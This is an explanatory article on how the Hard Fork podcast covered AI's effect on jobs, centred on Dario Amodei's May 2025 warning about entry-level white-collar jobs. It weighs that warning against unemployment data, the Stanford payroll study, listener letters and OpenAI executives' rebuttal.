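# Hard Fork on AI and jobs, including Dario Amodei's white-collar warning

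## The podcast and Amodei's warning of May 2025

Hard Fork was a weekly technology podcast from The New York Times. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the paper, and Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, hosted it from autumn 2022 until its last episode in September 2026. For most of that time its main subject was artificial intelligence, and from spring 2025 the hosts repeatedly discussed whether AI would take people's jobs, above all the office jobs in which graduates start their careers. On 28 May 2025 the news site Axios reported a warning from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Roose and Newton discussed the warning on the show the same week.

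### The show and its disclosures

Newton (2026) recalled in *What was Hard Fork?* that the hosts pitched the podcast in 2021, during a cryptocurrency boom, and expected to cover attempts to rebuild the internet on blockchains. By the time it launched, crypto was in decline. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks later, and about four months after the launch Roose had a long, unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Newton credits that conversation with bringing AI safety into mainstream discussion. The audience encouraged the shift to AI: "The more we talked about AI, the more people listened." Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google became regular guests, as did teachers, students and doctors whose work AI was starting to disrupt.

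The show ended because its hosts wanted to own what they made. In June 2026, Roose announced in *Leaving The Times* that the two would start a media company "that takes AI progress seriously". They had done so for years, which made them more willing than many journalists to treat a forecast like Amodei's as a real possibility.

The hosts repeatedly disclosed on the show that the New York Times Company is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright and that Newton's partner works at Anthropic. Newton explains the second disclosure in Platformer's *Ethics policy*. His partner became a software engineer at Anthropic in January 2025, having found the job independently of Newton. The couple live together and share household expenses but otherwise keep their finances separate, and the partner is not a source for Newton's reporting. They got engaged in February 2026, and Hard Fork opened an episode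 that month with joke wedding hashtags, one about having a husband at Anthropic.

These ties matter when the hosts discuss an Anthropic forecast about jobs. A prediction that AI will soon do half of junior office work is a warning, but it is also a claim about how good Anthropic's products will be, and Newton's household, which draws a salary from Anthropic, stands to gain if employers believe it. The lawsuit creates a different interest because it sets Roose's employer against one of Anthropic's main competitors. Neither tie is evidence that the hosts shaded their views, and Newton expected the job losses to come more slowly than Roose did.

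The disclosures came awkwardly late, though. In Hard Fork's *The A.I. Jobpocalypse + Building at Anthropic with Mike Krieger* (2025), released on 30 May, Roose cited Amodei's forecast in the opening segment on jobs, but the formal disclosures came only afterwards, before an interview with Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer. The only earlier hint was a passing joke. When the hosts muddled the name of the newest Claude model, Roose teased Newton that it was as if his boyfriend didn't work there. Newton's stricter rule for Platformer is to link to the disclosure at the top of any column mainly about Anthropic, its competitors or the AI industry. Under that rule, the podcast's disclosure would have come before the jobs segment.

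Amodei was a guest on the show in July 2023, in Hard Fork's *Dario Amodei, C.E.O. of Anthropic, on the Paradoxes of A.I. Safety* (2023), and again three months before the Axios interview, in Hard Fork's *Anthropic’s C.E.O. Dario Amodei on Surviving the A.I. Endgame* (2025). The show's descriptions of the two episodes don't mention jobs. The first describes a conversation about anxiety over AI and the difficulty of building it safely, and the second lists a new Claude model, competition with China, and Amodei's hopes and fears for the next two years.

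### What Amodei told Axios

Axios's *Behind the Curtain* column, based on an interview in Amodei's San Francisco office, opened with his forecast for the next one to five years: AI "could wipe out half" of entry-level office jobs, and the unemployment rate could climb to between 10 and 20 percent. That wording is Axios's paraphrase of Amodei. "Bloodbath" is also Axios's word, used in the headline and twice in the text but in none of Amodei's quoted remarks. Roose repeated it on the podcast two days later.

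The quotation from Amodei that comes closest to the forecast describes a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10 percent a year, the budget balances "and 20% of people don't have jobs." He presumably meant the unemployment rate, because about 40 percent of Americans aged 16 and over already had no job in May 2025, most of them retired, studying or otherwise not looking for one. The paraphrase does seem to represent him fairly on the loss of entry-level jobs. Fortune (2026) reported that he made the same prediction in January 2026, in an essay and on stage at Davos.

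The warning combines a forecast about one group of jobs with a forecast about national unemployment. Axios joined them with an "and", without saying that one would cause the other. The same day, Morris (2025), in *Anthropic CEO warns AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs*, wrote that the job losses could cause the rise in unemployment, and shortened "one to five years" to "within five years". On the podcast, Roose kept the one-to-five-year range but left out unemployment.

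Axios does not define "entry-level white-collar". The phrase ordinarily means a first office or professional job that needs little experience, such as junior programmer, paralegal or analyst. The column names the fields Amodei had in mind (technology, finance, law and consulting, among others), but the particular occupations come from other people. Aneesh Raman, an executive at LinkedIn, listed junior software developers, junior paralegals, first-year law associates and young retail staff. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, spoke of administrative, managerial and tech jobs held by people under 30. These groups differ, and neither fits the phrase exactly, because retail staff are not usually white-collar and managers under 30 are not usually entry-level.

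Without a definition, nobody can say how many jobs "half" would be or tell when half of them have gone. Researchers can use a stand-in, such as recent graduates, whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York defines as people aged 22 to 27 with a bachelor's degree or higher. This stand-in is imperfect because many graduates that age work outside offices or have already moved past their first job.

Amodei expected the job losses to come from AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, using tools and checking their work. In May 2025, according to Anthropic's research, people were using AI models mainly to help with work that a person still did. Amodei thought use would shift toward models doing the job outright in "as little as a couple of years or less".

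Axios then laid out a sequence that it attributed to "Amodei and others". AI companies keep improving their models. The government says little because it worries about losing ground to China or alarming workers, and most people pay no attention. Then, almost overnight, employers see how much they could save. They stop opening new positions, stop replacing people who leave, and then replace existing staff with agents.

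If that order is right, the early damage involves no layoffs, and graduates who can't find work because of a hiring freeze do not appear in layoff announcements. Yet layoffs made up much of the evidence Axios offered that the process had begun: 6,000 at Microsoft, 1,500 corporate jobs at Walmart and 500 at CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company. Axios quoted only CrowdStrike as citing AI, and even a stated reason is weak evidence, because companies sometimes blame AI for layoffs they wanted anyway, a practice known as AI-washing.

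Axios's own hiring rule fits the sequence better. Its managers must explain why AI won't be doing a job before they get approval to fill it. The technology industry calls this kind of rule an AI-first policy, which requires staff to check whether AI can do a task before hiring a person for it.

Amodei said he was speaking out because AI companies have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". He said most workers were unaware of the risk, and he wanted companies and government to stop "sugar-coating" it. He also argued that democracy depends on the leverage ordinary people have because the economy needs their work, and that inequality becomes frightening if AI leaves many of them unable to contribute.

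The obvious objection is that a chief executive who warns about the power of his product is also advertising it. Amodei gave the interview after a day on stage promoting Claude 4, and he raised the objection himself. He answered that sceptics should ask what happens if the warnings are right. That is a reason to prepare, but it isn't evidence that the forecast is correct. He also proposed taxing his own company, which counts against the charge of salesmanship, although he risked little by proposing it because Congress shows no sign of passing such a tax.

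For the opposing view, Axios cited Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who had written that a lamplighter of the past would find today's prosperity unimaginable. Amodei could agree with that, since his own scenario includes very fast growth. They disagree over what happens to workers in the meantime.

The column ends with a list of remedies, which Axios drew from Anthropic and from others, so not all of them are Amodei's. The ones it ties to him directly are these:

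- **Warning people.** Amodei called this the first step. Anthropic had set up an Economic Index, which publishes data on how people in different occupations use Claude, and a council of economic advisers.
- **Taxing the winners.** He expected taxes "on people like me", and perhaps on AI companies specifically.
- **A "token tax".** Each time a customer uses a model and the AI company makes money, perhaps 3 percent of that revenue would go to the government for redistribution.

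The list also included job retraining, help for workers learning to use AI in their current jobs, and better briefings for Congress. Amodei left open how the government would distribute the revenue from the token tax. One way would be a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone.

Axios wrote that the tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advances as Amodei expects. At 3 percent, raising $1 trillion would require about $33 trillion in AI revenue, more than the US economy produced in 2025. The tax could therefore raise trillions only over many years, or in an economy far larger than today's.

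### What 10 to 20 percent unemployment would mean

The unemployment forecast is easier to make precise, because the government measures unemployment every month. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force (people working or looking for work) that has no job. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2025), the US labour force in May 2025 was 170.5 million people. Of these, 7.2 million, or 4.2 percent, were unemployed. If the labour force stays the same size, Amodei's range works out as follows.

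| Unemployment rate | People unemployed | Increase from May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2% (May 2025) | 7.2 million | – |
| 10% | 17.1 million | 9.8 million |
| 20% | 34.1 million | 26.9 million |

So the forecast means roughly 10 to 27 million more people out of work. The layoffs Axios listed total 8,000, less than a thousandth of the lower figure.

The table also allows a rough check on whether the two forecasts are consistent. Suppose that every extra unemployed person had lost an entry-level white-collar job, and that half of all such jobs had gone. For unemployment to reach 10 percent, there would have to be about 20 million of these jobs to begin with, equal to 12 percent of the roughly 163 million Americans employed in May 2025. For it to reach 20 percent, there would have to be about 54 million, or 33 percent. A broad definition of entry-level white-collar work could conceivably cover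 12 percent of all jobs but not a third, so 20 percent unemployment would require losses well beyond entry-level office work.

The official unemployment rate could also understate the damage, because it leaves out anyone who has not looked for work in the previous four weeks. In the Bureau's household survey for May 2025, the number of people with jobs fell by 696,000, but the rate did not change, because the labour force shrank by 625,000 and the number of unemployed rose by only 71,000. The survey is noisy, but the drop in employment was larger than the change of about 600,000 that the Bureau treats as statistically significant. If large numbers of graduates gave up looking for work, unemployment could likewise stay well under 10 percent while many of them had no job.

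The severity of the forecast also depends greatly on the time window. An extra 9.8 million unemployed over five years is about 164,000 a month. An extra 26.9 million within one year is 2.2 million a month, nearly fourteen times as fast. Both scenarios fit what Axios reported, and Amodei attached no probability to either.

Counting from the interview, the window closes between May 2026 and May 2030. The early date has passed without anything like the predicted rise in unemployment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put the rate at 4.1 percent in October 2026, slightly lower than when Amodei spoke. Fortune (2026) reported that by May 2026 he was also talking about jobs changing as well as disappearing. The late date is more than three years away and may not be fixed. When Amodei repeated the prediction about entry-level jobs in January 2026, he again allowed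 five years, which would move the late date to January 2031.

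## The hosts' debate of 30 May 2025 and the hiring data

Roose built the opening segment of The New York Times' *The A.I. Jobpocalypse* (2025) around a column he had written that week, which The Star reprinted as *For some recent graduates in the US, the AI job apocalypse*. The column drew on several months of conversations with economists, executives and young job seekers. Many of them described an emerging crisis for entry-level workers, which Roose attributed at least partly to AI. He thought the economic data showed "only the tip of the iceberg". On the show he presented three kinds of evidence. Newton played the sceptic but accepted a good deal of it.

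### Roose's evidence

Roose began with the unemployment rate for recent college graduates, then about 5.8 percent. He said it had risen about 30 percent since 2022, which implies a rate of roughly 4.5 percent that year. The New York Fed had written that conditions for these graduates had "deteriorated noticeably". In the column he also cited Oxford Economics, a research firm, which found the unemployment concentrated in technical fields such as finance and computer science, where AI had improved fastest. But he told Newton that the economists he consulted could not yet see in large samples that AI was displacing workers.

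AI agents worried him too. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4 and said it could write code for hours without stopping. One client had run it on a real coding task for seven hours.

Pokémon came up because AI companies had begun testing their agents on the games without first training them to play. A player has to visit places, complete tasks and beat a series of rivals to progress. Google had announced the week before that its Gemini 2.5 model had finished one of the games. Researchers told Roose that the real aim was to automate office work, since some of the same techniques could train a model to do the job of a junior programmer, paralegal or consultant. Newton said that a job made up mostly of emails and spreadsheets is "a kind of video game". Both require a long chain of steps, but the comparison is weaker on feedback, because a game registers every win and loss and nothing automatically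 scores a market analysis or a legal memo.

Roose's remaining evidence was the spread of AI-first policies at companies such as Shopify and Duolingo. His column cited one executive who said his company had stopped hiring programmers below mid-level. Another said a single data scientist at his start-up did the kind of work that had taken 75 people at his previous company. Roose named neither executive, so readers cannot check the claims. Newton added other examples, including IBM, whose chief executive said AI agents had replaced the work of 200 human resources employees. By its own account, IBM spent the savings on hiring more programmers and salespeople, so its total number of jobs may not have fallen.

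Roose also worried about losing the training that junior work provides. In his first journalism job he wrote up company earnings reports, which was dull but taught him to read an earnings statement. Companies were now telling him that a mid-level engineer with AI tools could do the debugging and code review that 22-year-olds used to do. The column adds that employers who expect junior jobs to vanish may stop training the people in them. That could lead to a shortage of experienced staff later, even if the forecast is wrong.

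### Newton's objections

Newton said plenty of explanations for the weak graduate job market might not involve AI, and listed tariffs, uncertainty from the Trump administration, and lingering disruption from the pandemic or even the Great Recession. Roose agreed that nobody knew how much of the unemployment was due to AI, but said the data didn't capture how eager AI companies were to replace workers. He said they saw potentially trillions of dollars in an AI that could stand in for a remote employee. That is a reason to expect future job losses, but it doesn't explain the 5.8 percent.

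Newton then raised AI-washing. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, had reportedly said the company would hire no engineers in 2025 because of AI. Newton looked at its careers page on the morning of the recording and found hundreds of engineering jobs. He acknowledged that something might have changed since the February report. Still, the example shows why an executive's statement about AI and hiring needs checking against what the company does.

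The hosts cited Klarna, a Swedish payments company, as evidence for both sides. Early in the segment, Newton said its AI agent was handling two thirds of customer service chats. Roose later conceded that Klarna had been backtracking because customers disliked the AI service, and that it would have to start hiring people again. He took this as a sign that hype tempts executives to act before the technology is ready. Workers can then lose their jobs even when AI cannot do the work, although some of the jobs at Klarna came back.

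Newton's last objection was that AI systems "still suck in super important ways". He pointed to a database of more than 100 cases in which lawyers had been caught citing court decisions that an AI had invented.

Roose answered by separating work that a computer can check from work that it can't. Code either runs or fails, so developers can improve a model through millions of rounds of trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Law and journalism have no comparable test of success, so Roose expected them to be harder to automate. He added that employers would compare an AI's errors with those of the people now doing the work, not with perfection. The hosts agreed that many chief executives would accept a system 20 percent worse than a human if it cost 80 percent less.

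A few minutes earlier, Roose had reported the labs' view that they needed no new breakthrough to automate a field, only the will to collect the data and build a training environment for it. But if most office work lacks a clear test of success, building that environment is itself a hard problem. Amodei's forecast depends on solving it, because the forecast covers half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, which include a great deal of work outside programming.

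By the end the hosts differed mainly over timing. Newton said he and Roose expected basically the same things to happen, but Roose thought they were imminent and Newton thought they would take several more years. Newton pointed out that online shopping still made up less than 20 percent of US commerce more than 25 years after Amazon began. He said the class of 2025 would "still probably find an entry level job in the end". Roose replied that he hoped Newton was right.

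### Unemployment among recent graduates

A year later the graduate unemployment rate had barely moved. In June 2026 it was 5.7 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for all workers, according to New York Fed figures reported in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (Gaines, 2026). By the third quarter it had fallen to 5.2 percent, its lowest in more than a year, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com. That was still above the 3.6 percent the New York Fed (2026) reported for March 2019. Roose was right that graduates' prospects had worsened, but the rate did not keep rising after he wrote about it, even as AI agents improved.

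The 1.6-point gap between graduates and all workers is a poor measure of what has happened to graduates. Poleg explains in *Graduate unemployment* that "all workers" covers everyone aged 16 to 65 who is not enrolled in school. Most of those people have far more experience than a 23-year-old. Many recent graduates are looking for their first job, which tends to raise their unemployment rate in any economy.

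People of the same age without a degree are a better comparison, and graduates have lower unemployment than they do. In the first quarter of 2026, the New York Fed's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates* put graduate unemployment at 5.7 percent. JBizNews' *College Grads Face Unemployment Above National Rate for Fifth Straight Year* reported a rate of 7.2 percent for young workers without a degree.

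But young graduates have lost ground compared with older ones. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, found that unemployment among graduates under 29 rose from an average of 3.1 percent in 2017–19 to 3.7 percent in 2022–25, while the rate among more experienced graduates fell from 1.9 to 1.8 percent. These are multi-year averages for a different age group, so they do not match the 5.7 percent figure.

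In *AI and young adult jobs*, Ozimek and Goldschlag, economists at the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, argue that the main flaw in the AI story is its reliance on the unemployment rate. They found that young adults without degrees had disproportionately stopped looking for work, which removed them from the rate and made it look better than it should for non-graduates. They therefore looked at the share of all 22- to 25-year-olds who have a job. That share had fallen for both graduates and non-graduates, and slightly more for non-graduates. Leaving out students made little difference.

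This counts against the claim that AI is taking graduates' jobs in particular. AI can do some work that needs no degree, but Ozimek and Goldschlag calculate that customer service representatives made up only 2.7 percent of employed people aged 22 to 25, and data entry workers 0.2 percent. These workers are too few to explain the weak job market among non-graduates, so something else must be hurting young people generally.

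The unemployment rate can also rise because more people start looking for work. The Economic Policy Institute, another think tank, found in its *Class of 2026* series that a growing share of young graduates were seeking jobs and that employment had not kept up. But the rate misses graduates who settle for work that doesn't usually require a degree. The New York Fed counts them as underemployed, and they made up 42.5 percent of recent graduates in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.5 percent in the first. Newton's prediction about the class of 2025 looks reasonable if any job counts, but less so if the job has to use the degree.

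A high unemployment rate among graduates therefore does not show that AI is the cause. A general hiring freeze would also raise the rate, because it hurts people who do not yet have a job. So would a shift to remote work that made employers reluctant to hire beginners. To isolate AI's effect, researchers need to compare jobs that AI can do with jobs that it cannot, among workers of the same age and over the same period.

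### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, first appeared in August 2025, three months after the episode. Its latest version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP. The three Stanford economists followed the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far a language model could do their tasks, then tracked employment in each group by age.

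Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs ended up 19 percent lower than if it had also grown 10 percent (89 instead of 110 for every 100 workers at the start). Older workers showed no comparable gap.

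The 19 percent is a shortfall relative to other young workers, not the share of jobs that disappeared. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell only 1.9 percent, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline in more exposed ones. The economists found no sign of widespread job losses.

News reports, including Gaines's, often give 16 percent instead. That figure comes from an earlier version of the study, which adjusted for shocks to individual firms. The first version made the same adjustment and gave 13 percent. On the present measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and widened by four points over the following year.

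Several details fit Roose and Amodei's account. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, as they would under an AI-first policy, not because more young people left or lost their jobs. The declines were also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task outright, while employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it to assist their own work. That comparison relies on Anthropic's data about how people use Claude, but the 19 percent figure does not, and the overall pattern held under five other measures of exposure.

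Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to show that AI caused the gap, and two of their own checks weaken the case. One adjusts for education, because jobs exposed to AI employ more graduates, so anything that hurt graduates generally would look like an effect of AI. In a separate comparison of the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, young workers' employment fell about 18 percentage points further in the most exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cut that difference to 9 points. In an alternative sample of firms, it cut it to 6, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. But if AI is good at exactly the kind of knowledge people learn at college, education is part of how AI affects jobs, and adjusting for it hides some of the effect.

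The other check used the American Community Survey, a large national survey by the Census Bureau. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 2 points in the survey and could have been zero, compared with 13 in the payroll data, so the 19 percent may not apply to the whole country. But in professional, information and financial services, the gaps in the two sources were similar, at 21 and 23 points. The sources differ mostly in education, health and public administration. For the office jobs Amodei had in mind, the national data support the payroll study better than the overall figure suggests.

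### Other explanations for the gap

Critics have focused on the timing. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two Google economists, point out that almost half the decline in the study's main example occupations, such as software engineering, had already happened by June 2023. Few employers could have reorganised their work around ChatGPT within seven months of its release. David Deming, a Harvard economist, told Gaines that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out.

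The payroll data support part of this. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs surged relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, peaked in mid-2020 and then fell back. It had returned to roughly its 2018–19 level by November 2022, where a simple correction should have ended, but the relative decline continued for more than three years. AI is an unlikely explanation for the drop in early 2023, but the timing objection is much weaker for the widening of the gap since July 2025.

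Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, blames the wider economy. Slok (2026), in *Mistaking a Hiring Freeze for a Robot*, argues that the industries most exposed to AI are also the most sensitive to higher interest rates, trade uncertainty and slowing immigration. In a "low-hire, low-fire" market, people with jobs keep them and newcomers can't get in. EPI's *Class of 2026* supports this, finding weak hiring across industries, not just those that employ many young graduates. Slok had gone further in April in *Busting the AI Youth Unemployment Myth* (2026), seeing no sign that recent graduates were having more trouble finding jobs than other groups. That is hard to reconcile with the "unusual gap" he charted in June.

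A hiring freeze explains why young people in general are struggling. It could also explain some of the difference between occupations. Jobs exposed to AI more often require a degree, so more of their recruits start at 22 or later and depend on current hiring. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree. Their 18-point estimate barely changed when they adjusted for interest rates, although they say their measure of sensitivity to rates, estimated from data before 2020, may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work.

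Remote work is the rival explanation with the most direct evidence. Emanuel and colleagues separated jobs that can be done from home, such as software engineering, from those that can't, such as mechanical engineering. Young graduates' unemployment rose by almost a percentage point in the first group between 2017–19 and 2022–24, while in the second it returned to normal, relative to older workers, soon after 2020. By a rough calculation, they attribute 64 percent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work. At a large company they also studied, people who sat near their colleagues got more feedback, which mattered most to the young. The company preferred experienced people when it hired for scattered teams.

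Their estimate stops in 2024, before the agents that alarmed Roose were on sale, so it can't rule out a larger role for AI since then. The payroll study also found the AI gap in jobs that people cannot do from home, and adjusting for remote work only reduced the 18 points to between 15 and 17. A study by Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounted for much more of the apparent AI effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed its method as closely as they could and got a different result, which they attributed to differences in the data.

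The best contrary evidence for 2026 comes from *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026). Fairlie and Wu examined unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August, when it tends to be high, and found no spike compared with earlier summers. Recent graduates' position had not worsened significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking added nearly two percentage points to the graduate rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

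Both this and the Stanford finding can be true. Fairlie and Wu measured whether graduates were out of work, while the payroll study measured which jobs young people held. If employers hire fewer junior programmers and those graduates find other work, the payroll gap grows but unemployment doesn't change.

Unemployment figures sorted by occupation have a similar limitation. They omit graduates who have never worked, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, found that since 2022 unemployment had risen 0.77 points among the workers most exposed to AI and 0.85 points among the least exposed. The analysis updates a 2025 paper by Goldschlag and Sarah Eckhardt, who found no difference on three of five measures of exposure and a small one on the other two, as Noahpinion recounts in *AI and jobs, again*. These results are good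 evidence against mass displacement but weaker evidence about beginners.

Anders Humlum, an economist at the University of Chicago, looks at employers instead. If AI were replacing juniors, he told Gaines, the firms that use it most should be hiring fewer of them. He cited a study of more than 21,000 US firms by the finance company Ramp and the research firm Revelio Labs. At the firms spending most on AI, the number of entry-level staff grew 12 percent in the two years after they adopted it. But companies that spend heavily on new technology are often growing anyway. They may also be taking business from competitors that then hire fewer juniors, so the result doesn't show what happened to entry-level jobs overall.

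## Anthropic, listeners and OpenAI respond, May and June 2025

Later in the 30 May episode, Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, told Roose and Newton that the company, one of the heaviest users of AI, had become hesitant to hire beginners. Over the next four weeks, the hosts read out listeners' letters about AI at work, then put Amodei's forecast to two OpenAI executives, who rejected it.

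### Krieger on junior staff

The hosts asked Krieger about Amodei's predictions that half of entry-level white-collar jobs would be lost and that the first billion-dollar company with a single human employee would appear in 2026. Amodei had made the second prediction at an event the week before, in answer to a question from Krieger.

Krieger thought the one-person company was inevitable. He co-founded Instagram, which had 13 people when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in 2012, and he said it could probably have managed with fewer. Amodei stood by his predicted date. Eastern Eye reported that he said "We're actually on track to achieve it" at Anthropic's developer conference in 2026. Such a company would be little evidence of what will happen to entry-level jobs. Instagram reached that value with a tiny staff ten years before ChatGPT, and technology companies kept hiring graduates.

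Asked whether early-career professionals faced a wipeout, Krieger described what he saw at work without answering yes or no. Anthropic's most experienced engineers had become "orchestrators", each running several copies of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and assigning them tasks. In the past they might have given some of those tasks to a new engineer, although Krieger stressed that a new engineer does more than write code. Anthropic now leaned towards hiring people with several years' experience.

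Krieger gave two reasons for the hesitancy about hiring beginners. Anthropic was a young organisation without a good internship programme or much practice at bringing new people on, and the junior role seemed likely to change over the next few years. Only the second reason concerns AI, so Anthropic's hiring is weaker evidence for Amodei's forecast than it first appears. Krieger said the company would still hire less experienced engineers who were extremely good at using Claude.

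Those recruits would need someone to teach them judgement. Without it, Krieger said, they could end up doing "seven hours of work to the wrong end", or producing code that nobody can maintain a year later. Roose had raised this training problem earlier in the episode, and Krieger offered no solution. Krieger was less sure what would happen in data entry and data processing, where an agent might do the work fairly reliably. People would still have to set up the agent and check its output, but he thought it unrealistic to expect these jobs to look the same in a year or two.

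One of the hosts then told Krieger that after conversations like this, listeners wrote in to ask why they should root for someone who is coming for their job and doesn't know what comes next. Krieger replied that for as long as possible he wanted to build products that helped people do their own work better. He said AI would "likely not" keep that role forever, but he thought an AI that could conceive of a company and run it was still years away.

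He also said that nobody was within six months to a year of working out which new jobs would appear or how the safety net should change, and that nobody needed to be yet. That suggests he did not expect the one-year version of Amodei's forecast, which would come true before anyone had a plan for it. The host complained that AI safety researchers treated job loss as a separate subject, even though a society with 15 or 20 percent unemployment among young graduates would not be safe. Krieger, whose company has separate teams for safety and for economic and societal effects, called this "a useful nudge".

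Krieger mentioned no layoffs. He described fewer openings for beginners at one company because experienced staff hand the work to an AI, which is what the Stanford economists would have expected to find behind their payroll figures. But this is one fast-growing company that makes the AI itself, and ordinary employers may not follow it.

### The listener mailbag

After the May episode, the hosts asked listeners whether AI was automating their jobs. They shared some of the replies on 13 June in Hard Fork's *Meta Bets on Scale + Apple's A.I. Struggles + Listeners on Job Automation* (2025).

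Sarah, a junior software engineer, graduated in 2022 and went straight to a job she loved. The year before she wrote, her employer laid off her entire team and replaced it with "cheaper human labor, not AI". After a gruelling search she joined a very large company, where, she wrote, "we all say that most of our code is written by AI now". She had wanted to leave since about her second week but found almost no openings for someone with two years' experience. She planned to hold on for a year and try to reach a mid-level job "before the ladder is pulled up behind me".

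The hosts found the letter heartbreaking and treated it as an example of what they had been talking about. That is only partly right, because Sarah had lost one job, but not to AI, and she feared losing her career. Their reading of her remark about code was more convincing. They took it to mean that her company was giving staff a reason to exaggerate how much they used AI, and warned that managers who believed the exaggeration might lay off people they needed. They also said that companies that neglected their junior staff would lose their future leaders.

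An anonymous head of sales and marketing wrote that their boss was "completely obsessed" with AI but did nothing meaningful with it himself. He had effectively frozen hiring for all process jobs because he believed AI could do them better and more cheaply. Although the company was growing rapidly, he challenged or ignored the writer's modest requests for staff because he had heard of some tool. The writer used AI every day and was not a sceptic, but needed "a few more human people" and complained that nobody accounted for the hours spent testing bad tools.

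Roose said a new kind of manager was emerging, the "AI addict boss", who thinks so much about where the technology is heading that he stops listening to employees who need three more people now. Newton thought the company was talking too much about tools and too little about its goals. Of all the letters, this one describes the clearest effect on jobs, which can happen even if AI can't do the work, as long as the boss believes it can.

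Joseph, the chief financial officer of a home remodelling business worth more than $150 million, wrote that he wanted AI to transform accounting and human resources, but his staff used it only to tidy up emails or write job postings. He believed AI should let the company "do more with fewer people", and that if his team did not adapt he would have to hire people who would. Newton said managers often see more value in new software than the workers who have to use it, and he expected many such clashes. He thought they might create openings for people like Sarah, who already knew the tools. Roose advised giving everyone the tools, setting aside a day for experiments and paying a bonus for the best idea. He thought companies did better when ideas came from staff than when management ordered them by memo to use AI.

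George, who runs customer support at the software start-up Clay, rotated his staff through product, engineering and marketing so that they could move into other departments. He reported no job losses. Roose liked the idea because people usually name support among the first jobs that AI will take, and he thought staff who did more than read from a script would remain valuable. Newton said support workers often understand a business better than its executives do. But rotation protects these workers only if other departments have vacancies, and the anonymous writer's sales and marketing teams could not get vacancies approved.

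A listener named Christian wrote that technology executives kept predicting enormous job losses, yet almost none had a concrete plan for them. He asked why the government shouldn't tax AI heavily, to compensate people and to slow things down while policy caught up. Roose cited Amodei's token tax and a study of unconditional cash payments that Altman had funded, but said most people he talked to in the industry offered no proposals or referred vaguely to the government. Newton answered that elected officials, not corporations, are responsible for running society and should already be drawing up plans.

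A mailbag like this cannot show how common these experiences are. The hosts had asked for stories about AI taking jobs, shortly after an episode with "Jobpocalypse" in its title, and people with nothing to report had little reason to write. The hosts then chose a handful from many replies. Three of the four people who described their workplaces were managers, which is not typical of the workforce. A letter also cannot establish why an employer did something. Sarah knew who had replaced her team, but a graduate who gets no reply to an application rarely learns whether AI was involved.

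Letters are better at showing how AI might change hiring, including in ways that official statistics would miss. The hiring freeze at the anonymous writer's company is a good example, and economists could look for others. None of these four people had lost a job to AI, even though the hosts had looked for such cases. Newton closed by saying that the effects on the job market were already starting to show, which the hiring freeze supports in a small way, and he predicted that they would probably accelerate.

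### OpenAI's answer to Amodei

Hard Fork held its first live show in San Francisco on 24 June and released the interview with OpenAI three days later. This time the hosts gave their disclosures at the start, well before anyone mentioned jobs. The disclosures were particularly relevant because the hosts were about to ask Sam Altman and Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, to judge a forecast by the head of Anthropic, where Newton's partner works. The two men walked on stage before their introduction, and Altman began by criticising the Times's lawsuit. Newton wrote afterwards, in Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics*, that he thought they had hoped to rattle the hosts. Altman apologised that night.

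When the hosts asked whether the two agreed with Amodei's forecast, the answer was no. "We have no evidence of this," Lightcap said, adding that Amodei was a scientist and ought to take an evidence-based approach. He said OpenAI worked with "every business under the sun" and had yet to see companies replacing entry-level jobs wholesale.

Lightcap expected the job market to change, as it had before. In 1900, he said, 40 percent of people worked in agriculture, and now 2 percent do. He called Microsoft Excel probably the greatest job displacer of the 20th century, and said that anyone who had worried about it when it arrived would look foolish in retrospect.

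The farming comparison shows that an economy can lose most of the jobs in one field and still find work for people, but it is much less reassuring about speed. On Lightcap's figures, agriculture's share of the workforce halved about once every 29 years, so most of the adjustment could happen as farmers retired and their children chose other work. Amodei warned of a halving within five years at most, which would hit people who had already trained for the jobs. The Excel comparison fits poorly because a spreadsheet needs someone to build it and decide what to calculate, while Amodei's forecast concerns agents that would take over the whole assignment.

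Lightcap's "no evidence" was also a stronger claim than he could support. He was looking for wholesale replacement, but the sequence Axios had described begins when companies stop opening junior posts. Four weeks earlier, Krieger had told the same podcast that Anthropic was leaning away from hiring beginners. The Stanford payroll study, released later, showed that young workers were already losing ground in jobs exposed to AI, whatever the cause.

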